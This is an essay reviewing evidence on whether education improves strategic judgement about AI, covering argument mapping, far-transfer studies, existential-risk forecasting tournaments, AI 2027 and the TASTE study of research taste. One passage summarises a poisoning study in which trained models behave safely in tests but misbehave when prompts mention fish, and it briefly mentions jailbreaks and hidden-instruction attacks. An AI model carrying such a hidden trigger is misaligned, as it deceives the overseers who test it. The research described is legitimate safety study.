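Students may gain more from a course that concentrates on practising one method. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) tested a 12-week seminar in argument mapping for first-year students at Princeton University. An argument map is a tree diagram with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections underneath. Claims that work only together share a bracket, while independent reasons get separate ones.

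Someone might argue that countries could verify a limit on the size of AI systems because large systems need many chips and inspectors can count chips. An argument map puts these two premises in one bracket because the argument fails if either is false. The claim that informers would also report violations is a separate reason, since it could still hold if nobody could count the chips. Mapping also shows unstated premises, such as that inspectors would know where all the data centres are.

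Students in the seminar mapped passages from professional philosophy in small groups during class, then spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets. Instructors gave them detailed comments, let them revise, and rarely explained the readings. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar in classes of fifteen. The comparison group was 56 other Princeton first-years, and the researchers focused on recruiting people who had wanted to take the seminar but hadn't found a place.

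Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students gained 2.6 questions on average and the others about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. This figure appears to be based on the spread of the students' gains. Starting scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.1 questions, so on that scale the seminar improved reasoning ability by about half a standard deviation. The seminar students had also started slightly behind. After adjusting for that, Cullen and colleagues estimated the advantage at 1.5 questions, or a bit under 0.4 standard deviations of the starting scores. This is still a large gain for one course, since four years of college are associated with a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations, though on different tests.

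The essays support the same conclusion. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay marked 15 by seminar students and 44 by students in an ordinary philosophy lecture course, all on the same readings and topics. The seminar students understood the arguments better and wrote more clearly and accurately. This second measure is useful because results in this field depend heavily on the test. Recent studies that used both LSAT questions and a popular critical thinking test found effects about three times as large on the popular test as on the LSAT questions.

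The comparison group took normal Princeton courses without any intensive training in argument. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the seminar's advantage could come from the diagrams, the personal feedback or simply the hours of careful reading. They also had to use the university's normal enrolment instead of assigning students at random. They tested students at the end of the semester, so their results can't show whether the benefit lasts. *An Accessible and User Friendly Argument Mapping App* (2023), a Daily Nous guest post presenting a mapping program, cites studies in which mapping also worked in online courses and worked better with software than on paper.

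A strategist would probably benefit from this course. Funders and policymakers read many long arguments about AI, and it helps them to know which premise to attack. But a student could map the argument for inspections perfectly without knowing whether any government would agree to them.

### Chess, music and memory drills

The best-known evidence against far transfer comes from attempts to make children generally cleverer. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined experiments that tested whether teaching children chess or music, or drilling their working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time), improved their intelligence, mathematics, reading and similar skills. At first the results looked fairly good, with chess raising scores by 0.34 standard deviations, music by 0.16 and memory practice by 0.12.

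Most of the benefit disappeared in better experiments. If one group of children starts an exciting new activity and the other does nothing, the first group may do better because of enthusiasm or because adults expect it to. An active control group gets a different new activity, which removes this advantage:

| Training | Effect against children who did nothing special | Effect against children given another activity |
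|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. Memory practice improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations, whether the control group was active or passive, so the children were learning something. Chess players score higher than other people on tests of general ability, but Sala and Gobet think this is mainly because clever people take up chess and do well at it. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) later pooled the meta-analyses and found almost no far transfer from any of the programmes when studies had proper control groups and random assignment.

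In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) dispute the result for music. They reanalysed Sala and Gobet's larger 2020 set of 54 music studies and found that some of the control groups had practised almost exactly what the final test measured. For instance, researchers trained some control children to recognise speech sounds, then compared them with music students on a test of speech sounds. A result of zero in such a study means that music lessons helped as much as direct practice. Bigand and Tillmann identified 21 such comparisons, and their reanalysis gave music an effect of 0.23.

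Their objection to those comparisons is convincing, but they chose which ones to remove after the data were public, and they admit that such decisions can change the result of any meta-analysis. If the estimate of 0.23 is right, music lessons move an average child to about the 59th percentile. That gain would matter to a school, but music lessons wouldn't make someone good at judging arms treaties.

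These studies are strong evidence against using puzzles and brain-training games to prepare for strategic work, but they are much less informative about degrees. *Cognitive Training* defines the practice as using demanding tasks or activities to improve general cognitive ability. An economics degree might do that too, but it also teaches facts and methods that apply outside the classroom. Sala and Gobet rely on Thorndike's theory that transfer depends on how much two activities have in common. On that theory, a course on bargaining between states should help someone judge a treaty, but learning a chess opening shouldn't. The Michigan results also fit the theory, since psychology students improved on questions that called for the methods they used every day. The children in the training experiments were also much younger than any strategist.

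Sala and Gobet advise schools and professional programmes to teach the material of a subject instead of general problem solving. A strategy course could follow this advice by teaching comparison groups through real disputes about AI. According to a report on transfer from NSF, the US government's science funding agency, people transfer a principle better if they understand it deeply and have seen it in very different examples. A teacher could therefore use a drug trial, a crime statistic and a claim about a language model as examples in the same week.

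### Methods or knowledge

The Michigan and Princeton studies support the claim that education can teach methods people use on unfamiliar problems. But the methods were specific, such as asking for a comparison group or finding a hidden premise, and students practised them constantly in their courses. This isn't evidence that studying many subjects improves reasoning in general. A strategist who lacks these methods would probably learn more from a good statistics course and an argument-mapping seminar than from a second degree in a randomly chosen subject.

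The argument for knowledge has less experimental support, mainly because these researchers weren't looking for it. Many of their questions required little outside information. For example, anyone could answer the one about the police chief without knowing how cities hire police chiefs. Real strategic questions do require outside information. The team leader couldn't work out from any general method whether managers would hold back a model that failed its tests.

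Some indirect evidence suggests that knowledge improves judgement. In the forecasting tournament, people who knew more about politics made more accurate forecasts, whereas a short list of reminders about political reasoning had no clear benefit. Chess research also suggests that experts depend on a great deal of specific knowledge. According to Sala and Gobet, masters recognise tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, and this knowledge is of little use outside chess. Strategic judgement may similarly depend on knowing many cases, although nobody can list all the cases that will matter for AI.

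If knowledge is the main benefit, a degree is often an inefficient way to get it. An engineer who needs to know how Congress works can read a textbook and talk to a former congressional aide. The strongest argument for breadth is that people don't always know what they need to look up. The historian might think of Soviet fears about spying within seconds of the minister's question, while an engineer might never think to look them up. One person can't study everything, so an organisation may do better by hiring people with different degrees and having them criticise one another's plans.

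A preliminary search found no study of whether any degree improves judgement about AI risk. A useful study would give students in several subjects a badly defined problem about AI at the start and end of their degrees. Each time, a random half of the students would also get a short briefing on the relevant laws, companies and historical cases. If history students improved more than chemistry students only among those without the briefing, their advantage would be mostly knowledge, much of which an employer could provide in writing. If their advantage were just as large among those with the briefing, they would probably have learned either a better way of reasoning about the problem or how to recognise which parts of the briefing mattered.

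## Forecasts about AI by specialists and by trained generalists

AI specialists and practised forecasters have made predictions on many of the same questions about AI, and the outcomes of some are now known. Their scores on those questions allow a rough comparison between subject knowledge and general forecasting skill.

The comparison is rough partly because superforecasters are a selected group who earned their records on a different subject, mostly world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the term for the top forecasters from the IARPA tournament and for people who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site.

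### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts as they went. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so on distant questions the institute paid people for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results:

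| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last row are AI specialists. They rated extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups' forecasts were closest on nuclear war.

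Hardly anyone changed their mind, despite months of discussion and financial incentives. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassment is far enough away. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But someone could also have good reasons to expect little danger by 2025 and a great deal by 2060.

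Participants gave more mundane explanations. One said that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time this participant had forgotten the question. The same person's team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and a single forecast about pandemics had taken 90 minutes. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He would also have preferred to argue about the few most important questions, but the organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over many.

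Given these problems, the tournament is weak evidence that discussion can't improve strategic judgement. In the earlier IARPA tournament, forecasters in teams did much better than those working alone, but their questions closed within months, so teams could learn which members were worth listening to. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in their 2022 proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that long-term debates tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh competing claims.

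The Forecasting Research Institute later tried a smaller format, bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. A concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. A teacher could set the same exercise, and students would learn to say what would change their minds even if they never found out who was right.

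It's also unclear how seriously to take the exact numbers. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. An employee of the institute thought the wording had probably affected tournament participants less than the public, but didn't say by how much. Ordinary forecasting practice helps little with such small probabilities. Even if someone could watch for a hundred separate events of this kind, they would most likely see none happen if the true risk of each were 0.38 per cent, and about three if it were 3 per cent.

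We also can't assume that education in the subject led the experts to their higher estimate. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Although some experts may have learned things that made them worried, others may have entered the field because they already were.

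### The forecasts that came due

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute could score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports what probability each group had given to four outcomes in AI. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters':

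| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

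Experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the experts were closer. On average, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7 per cent.

Each ratio measures how strongly one result favours the experts' view of AI. The four results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which probably explains most of each result. We therefore can't multiply the ratios, which would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Together, the four results are worth not much more than a single one, which would favour the experts by something like 2 or 4 to 1.

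The experts' advantage on AI may also have come from a tendency to expect faster progress in their own field, whatever the field. On climate technology, that tendency made experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People may choose a field because they expect it to advance quickly, and in 2022 that expectation happened to be more accurate for AI than for hydrogen.

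Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields did almost equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So either specialist knowledge or a record of good forecasting seems to help, although people with either may simply have tried harder.

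Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and such formulas predict these well. Still, a strategist can learn to extend a trend in an afternoon and should probably do that before trying a more complex method. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. An organisation that already has several reasonable forecasters can start using their median immediately, and this might improve its forecasts more than years of extra study for one of them.

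The superforecasters' mistake about AI also shows a limit of their training. They had learned to start from a comparison class. If many of them put AI in the class of technologies that enthusiasts keep overselling, as McCluskey's account suggests, this method would have led them to low probabilities. Someone who started from recent test scores, which were rising quickly, would have done better. The experts' education had taught them enough about AI to see which class was more relevant, and a short course in probability doesn't teach that.

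### Experts in 2026

The institute now puts new questions to AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy experts and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that will run for three years. In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, one topic was the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An 80 per cent time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert two hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

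| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, an Anthropic model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year, and it covered 84 per cent of the rise that the median expert had expected by then.

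The experts' two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. They imply a doubling time of about seven months for the rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, then two and a half to three years for the rise to 8 hours in 2030. The superforecasters expected nearly the same initial growth, but their forecast for 2028 implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months after that, a much milder slowdown. An expert could have a reason to predict a sudden slowdown, and group medians needn't be consistent in the way one person's forecasts should be. Still, checking one's forecasts for consistency is a simple habit that training can teach, and the superforecasters appear to have done it better here.

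Superforecasters are also no longer the more sceptical group on every question. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, a person who held the median expert's views would give it about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

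Part of the change since 2022 comes from the institute's choice of experts. The tournament drew heavily on people who already worried about existential risk, while the panel has many economists and highly cited scientists. But superforecasters have changed their minds too. In 2025 and again in 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so more than half of the gap closed in nine months. Four months of argument in 2022 had reduced the disagreement between the two groups much less. This suggests that news about AI persuades superforecasters more easily than arguments from specialists do, though the questions were different and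 the scale is vague.

The AGI forecast is also partly a prediction about the panel, since it depends on what a majority of the members will say. Such forecasts are easy to misread. The institute revised its first report on the panel after readers found that it had misinterpreted a question about what panellists would later decide. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, a forum post, also criticised the same survey for offering slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 with no option for "none of these", which left no accurate choice for someone who believed AI was about to stall.

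The panel's date for AGI is still not dependable. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and concludes that none of them seems especially reliable, although every group had moved its estimates earlier. That shared shift is some evidence that AGI will arrive sooner than they had expected, but the groups were all reacting to the same few years of news.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

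Most forecasters answer one question at a time. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, instead wrote AI 2027, a detailed story published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. A story like this forces its writers to decide how chips, money, governments and AI abilities affect one another, so it's closer to answering a strategic question than a single probability is. The writers also put dates and numbers in it, and early in 2026 they graded them in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). These are some of the results:

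| Topic | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over the others | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group judged that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. Progress on the coding test was much slower. The best score started at 72 per cent and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, although faulty problems in the test may have held it down. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, but several were easy, and the writers admit that some described things that were already true.

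The figure of 65 per cent depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged categories instead of individual predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. Progress on time horizons was 66 per cent as fast as on the graph the group first published, but that graph contained an error, and progress was 104 per cent as fast as on a corrected one. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, put reality about one month behind the story after roughly six months. That would be a speed of about 83 per cent, which is higher than the group's own estimate. The group later added that revenue had moved further ahead of the story and that the valuation had roughly caught up.

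The group used the grades to revise its forecast, which is the most teachable part of the exercise. At 65 per cent of the story's speed, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group's forecasts moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Any student of strategy could do the same by writing down a dated picture of the next two years and correcting it every few months. But the method only adjusts the speed, so the 65 per cent figure would be of little use if events took a different route, such as governments halting development.

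Numerical forecasts are also easier to grade than the parts of the story that matter most for safety. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Another reader quoted a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" estimate, which OAISI's reading group studied. Cotra was close on company spending and the cost of computing power. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the review put the real figure at 200 per cent. Over four years, the first rate makes training about 3 times as efficient and the second 81 times. Cotra was less sure of this estimate than of any other. Her specialist knowledge was enough to build the model and find its weak point, but she relied mainly on a study of an easy task, where progress had been slower.

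A larger group with a similar outlook had a mixed forecasting record in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and many expecting AI to surpass human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 per cent, against a result of 40.7) and on a test of machine-learning research tasks. They were too low on cybersecurity (62 per cent, against 82) and on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year ($16 billion, against $30.4 billion). They were too high on the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem (about 2 per cent, against about 0.6).

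The pattern makes sense if these forecasters had learned mainly from test scores. They saw new scores often and knew how the tests worked, but had much less practice predicting what customers and voters would do. A strategist who has to predict how the public will respond to AI may learn more from working on a few election campaigns than from following model releases for another year.

### Accuracy now and judgement about 2100

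Forecasters' short-range accuracy has so far given little guidance about whose views on extinction to adopt. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

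These results are less surprising than they sound, because the tournament participants who were most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two people who make the same forecasts for the next three years will get the same scores, however much they disagree about the rest of the century. The short-range questions were a fair test of accuracy, but they could hardly have shown which side was right about extinction.

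More questions will resolve in 2030, and some may separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but will barely favour the superforecasters, by 99 to 91, if he doesn't. The experts' warnings about AI can therefore remain almost as credible after many uneventful years. Teachers who use forecasting scores should explain this before students draw conclusions from them.

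Funders need more than accurate forecasts to decide what to support. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although they disagreed about the chance of extinction by a factor of eight. The superforecasters may have thought that other people were neglecting the problem, or that money would achieve more there.

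## Whether researchers and AI systems agree on what is worth researching

People who disagree about extinction can still agree that AI deserves the most money, but a funder must still choose between projects. This takes research taste, and programmes that teach it rely heavily on mentors. One mentor's answer is a good guide only if other experienced people would give the same answer. In 2026 a team working with Anthropic measured how often experienced people agree, mainly to find out whether AI systems could choose projects instead.

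### How TASTE collected its judgements

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each proposal described a four-month project for one or two people.

These proposals were only starting points. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked backwards from each one to a question that could have prompted it. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious hidden instructions do well in tests but fail against new attacks once a product is in use. The team kept 45 questions, including some it wrote itself. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and automated filters cut these to three per question, or 135 in all. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human ones.

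Ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals. Four researchers read each set of three. Working alone, they gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their answers. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

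Partners who have just talked will agree more, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard the conversation.

### Agreement compared with chance

Two people who choose between proposals by tossing coins will agree half the time. The researchers often did little better:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
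|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Agreement was clearly above chance only for strongly confident judgements after discussion, where it reached 68 per cent, and these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. Discussion didn't raise agreement in general. It may have helped people recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence, but the rise from 59 to 68 per cent could also be luck, because it is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

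Agreement between researchers gives a rough estimate of their skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently spots it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 68 per cent then corresponds to a *p* of 0.8, which would be a useful level of skill. Agreement of 53 per cent corresponds to a *p* of 0.62, though with this much data that is hard to distinguish from guessing.

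The proposals were also hard to tell apart in quality, and about 72 per cent of all scores were 2 or 3. The researchers would probably have agreed more often about a set that included brilliant and hopeless ideas, so their low agreement doesn't mean that they have no taste in common.

### How the team chose the final pairs

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions. These criteria left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the first researcher's preferences in these pairs 77 per cent of the time. A more usual measure, which counts only pairs where another person rated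 both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 pairs.

These figures describe the easier choices. A funder with a hundred applications can quickly reject the worst and needs judgement mostly for the ones near the cut-off, where scores are close and confidence is low. The team did not remove pairs just because other researchers disagreed, and on 16 of the 92 pairs, the other researchers mostly preferred the opposite proposal.

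The final pairs also come from few people and few proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences and another supplied 27. Four proposals account for 40 pairs, and without those pairs, agreement falls to about 70 per cent.

Reviewers of finished papers don't agree much more. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Together these figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. Committees that each accepted a random quarter would disagree on 37.5 per cent. We can compare both kinds of judgement by asking how far each gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

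| Judgements | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals, all judgements before discussion | 53% | 50% | 6% |
| Proposals, strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 50% | 36% |
| Proposals, final pairs | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| NeurIPS papers | about 75% | about 62% | about 33% |

### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

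| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One person had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other causes | about 19% |

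People can learn to read more carefully, know the field more widely and write more clearly, which could remove about a third of these disagreements. Disagreements about whether a technique will work are harder to settle because somebody has to run the experiment. Disagreements about how much each consideration matters may never go away. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple project to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, leave detectable traces, but her partner thought it unoriginal. After hearing each other's reasons, they mostly kept their preferences.

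### Good taste or local fashion

None of the proposals were carried out, so it is unknown whether the preferred ones would have produced better research. The raters were also told to judge as mentors on Anthropic's programme would, and to give a 5 to ideas that might suit Anthropic's own research blog. In the formula above, *p* could equally be the chance of spotting what Anthropic and organisations close to it currently like. The agreement may reflect sound judgement, these current preferences or both, and a mentor could teach the preferences just as easily as the judgement.

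*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) used the speed at which papers gather citations instead of expert ratings. But citations also measure what other researchers find interesting, which Mahajan and colleagues suspected was a flawed substitute for quality. A better test would have teams carry out a random selection of highly and poorly rated proposals, then ask outsiders to compare the results without knowing the ratings. Even then, the outsiders could judge whether a project had taught them something, but probably not whether it had made a disaster less likely.

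### How the models scored

Nineteen AI models predicted which proposal the researcher had preferred in each of the 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, at 41. Each score had a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If all nineteen had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60 per cent would have been about even. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent with more reasoning effort, so the result may not be luck alone. Models with greater general ability did not reliably score higher. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56 per cent, while the much stronger Opus 5 scored 51.

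The instructions told the models to ignore how directly a proposal answered its question, but many judged by that anyway when both proposals answered the same question, which caused some of their errors. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points on average, though there were only 18 such pairs. On pairs from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent accuracy.

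The gap between 60 and 77 per cent also exaggerates the researchers' advantage. They had discussed the proposals, whereas the models had no partner, so a researcher working alone might not have beaten Fable 5. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the study's authors accepted that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion.

In December 2025 the team also entered two AI-written ideas, from a different system, among proposals for Anthropic's next group of fellows. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The selectors didn't notice that a model had written either. However, the team had picked these two from 40, so the middling result is partly due to human taste, and Baig and colleagues think the result may also partly reflect how little time reviewers had.

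### Predicting experiments and running them

A researcher with a promising result still has to decide which experiments would make it convincing. In *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, roytburg and Shi (2026) took four safety papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to predict the missing experiments. Each model could make up to 64 proposals at a time. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged whether each proposal, including its own, matched a hidden experiment.

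Results varied more between papers than between AI systems. Together, the systems found all eight hidden parts of one paper but only two of seven in the hardest one. In that paper, researchers had trained models on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. The trained models seemed safe in ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The AI systems predicted obvious follow-ups, such as changing the proportion of poisonous recipes, but none connected the result to inoculation prompting, the subject of five of the seven hidden parts. In this technique, developers tell a model to behave badly while training it on bad examples, so that it will behave well without the instruction.

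This pattern suggests that models can already supply many of the routine checks that reviewers expect, but have more trouble when the next step depends on a connection to another line of work. The evidence is limited, because four papers are very few and a published paper doesn't show the only good way to continue. For example, one model proposed giving investigators the finished system without its training data, to see whether they could find the trigger. This was a sensible experiment, but it scored nothing because it wasn't in the published paper.

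Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement over a whole project. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and separate credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission, and gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

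The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas resembled the human authors', but the agents tested the most ambitious ones on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance. But the agents gave serious flaws about as much weight as minor ones, and responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

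The reviewers may have been harsher because they had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. But the failures were consistent, and a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions reproduced nearly all of them. Twelve of the study's contributors made predictions before the experiment. Of the eleven who answered the question about engineering, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their mistake is a reason to be cautious about assuming that AI will never manage strategic work.

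### Which human skills to develop

AI companies already divide their work in roughly this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research staff now get 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day of human labour, but that "People still set our research priorities" and decide which ideas to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write, but this is weaker evidence that people do the planning than it may seem, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. OpenAI may also keep these decisions with people for reasons of control, regardless of what the agents can do.

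Forethought expects AI systems' strategic judgement to lag mainly because it is hard to train. Correct answers are hard to produce, few people are good enough to rate a model's attempts, and models have seen few examples of excellent strategic thinking. The training data and tests that Forethought proposes, along with other preparation, might bring automated strategic research forward by three to six months. But Forethought thinks useful training would probably take dozens of times more human ratings than researchers have collected so far. Collecting them could take a lot of time, since TASTE's ten researchers spent about 90 hours producing 92 usable pairs. If raters agree only slightly more than chance, more ratings may mostly teach a model the raters' individual quirks.

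AI systems could instead develop strategic judgement soon after their other abilities. Companies have a strong reason to automate research taste because, as Mahajan and colleagues argue, a model that picks better experiments gets more out of the same chips. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes early signs that AI agents could soon improve the stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, though the agents relied on tests that only approximate real misbehaviour. Models can practise choosing experiments where results come back quickly. As with people, the outcome may depend on whether that skill carries over to questions that nobody can check. The TASTE author who replied to readers considered this uncertain, and thought models would already be much stronger if such skills transferred easily.

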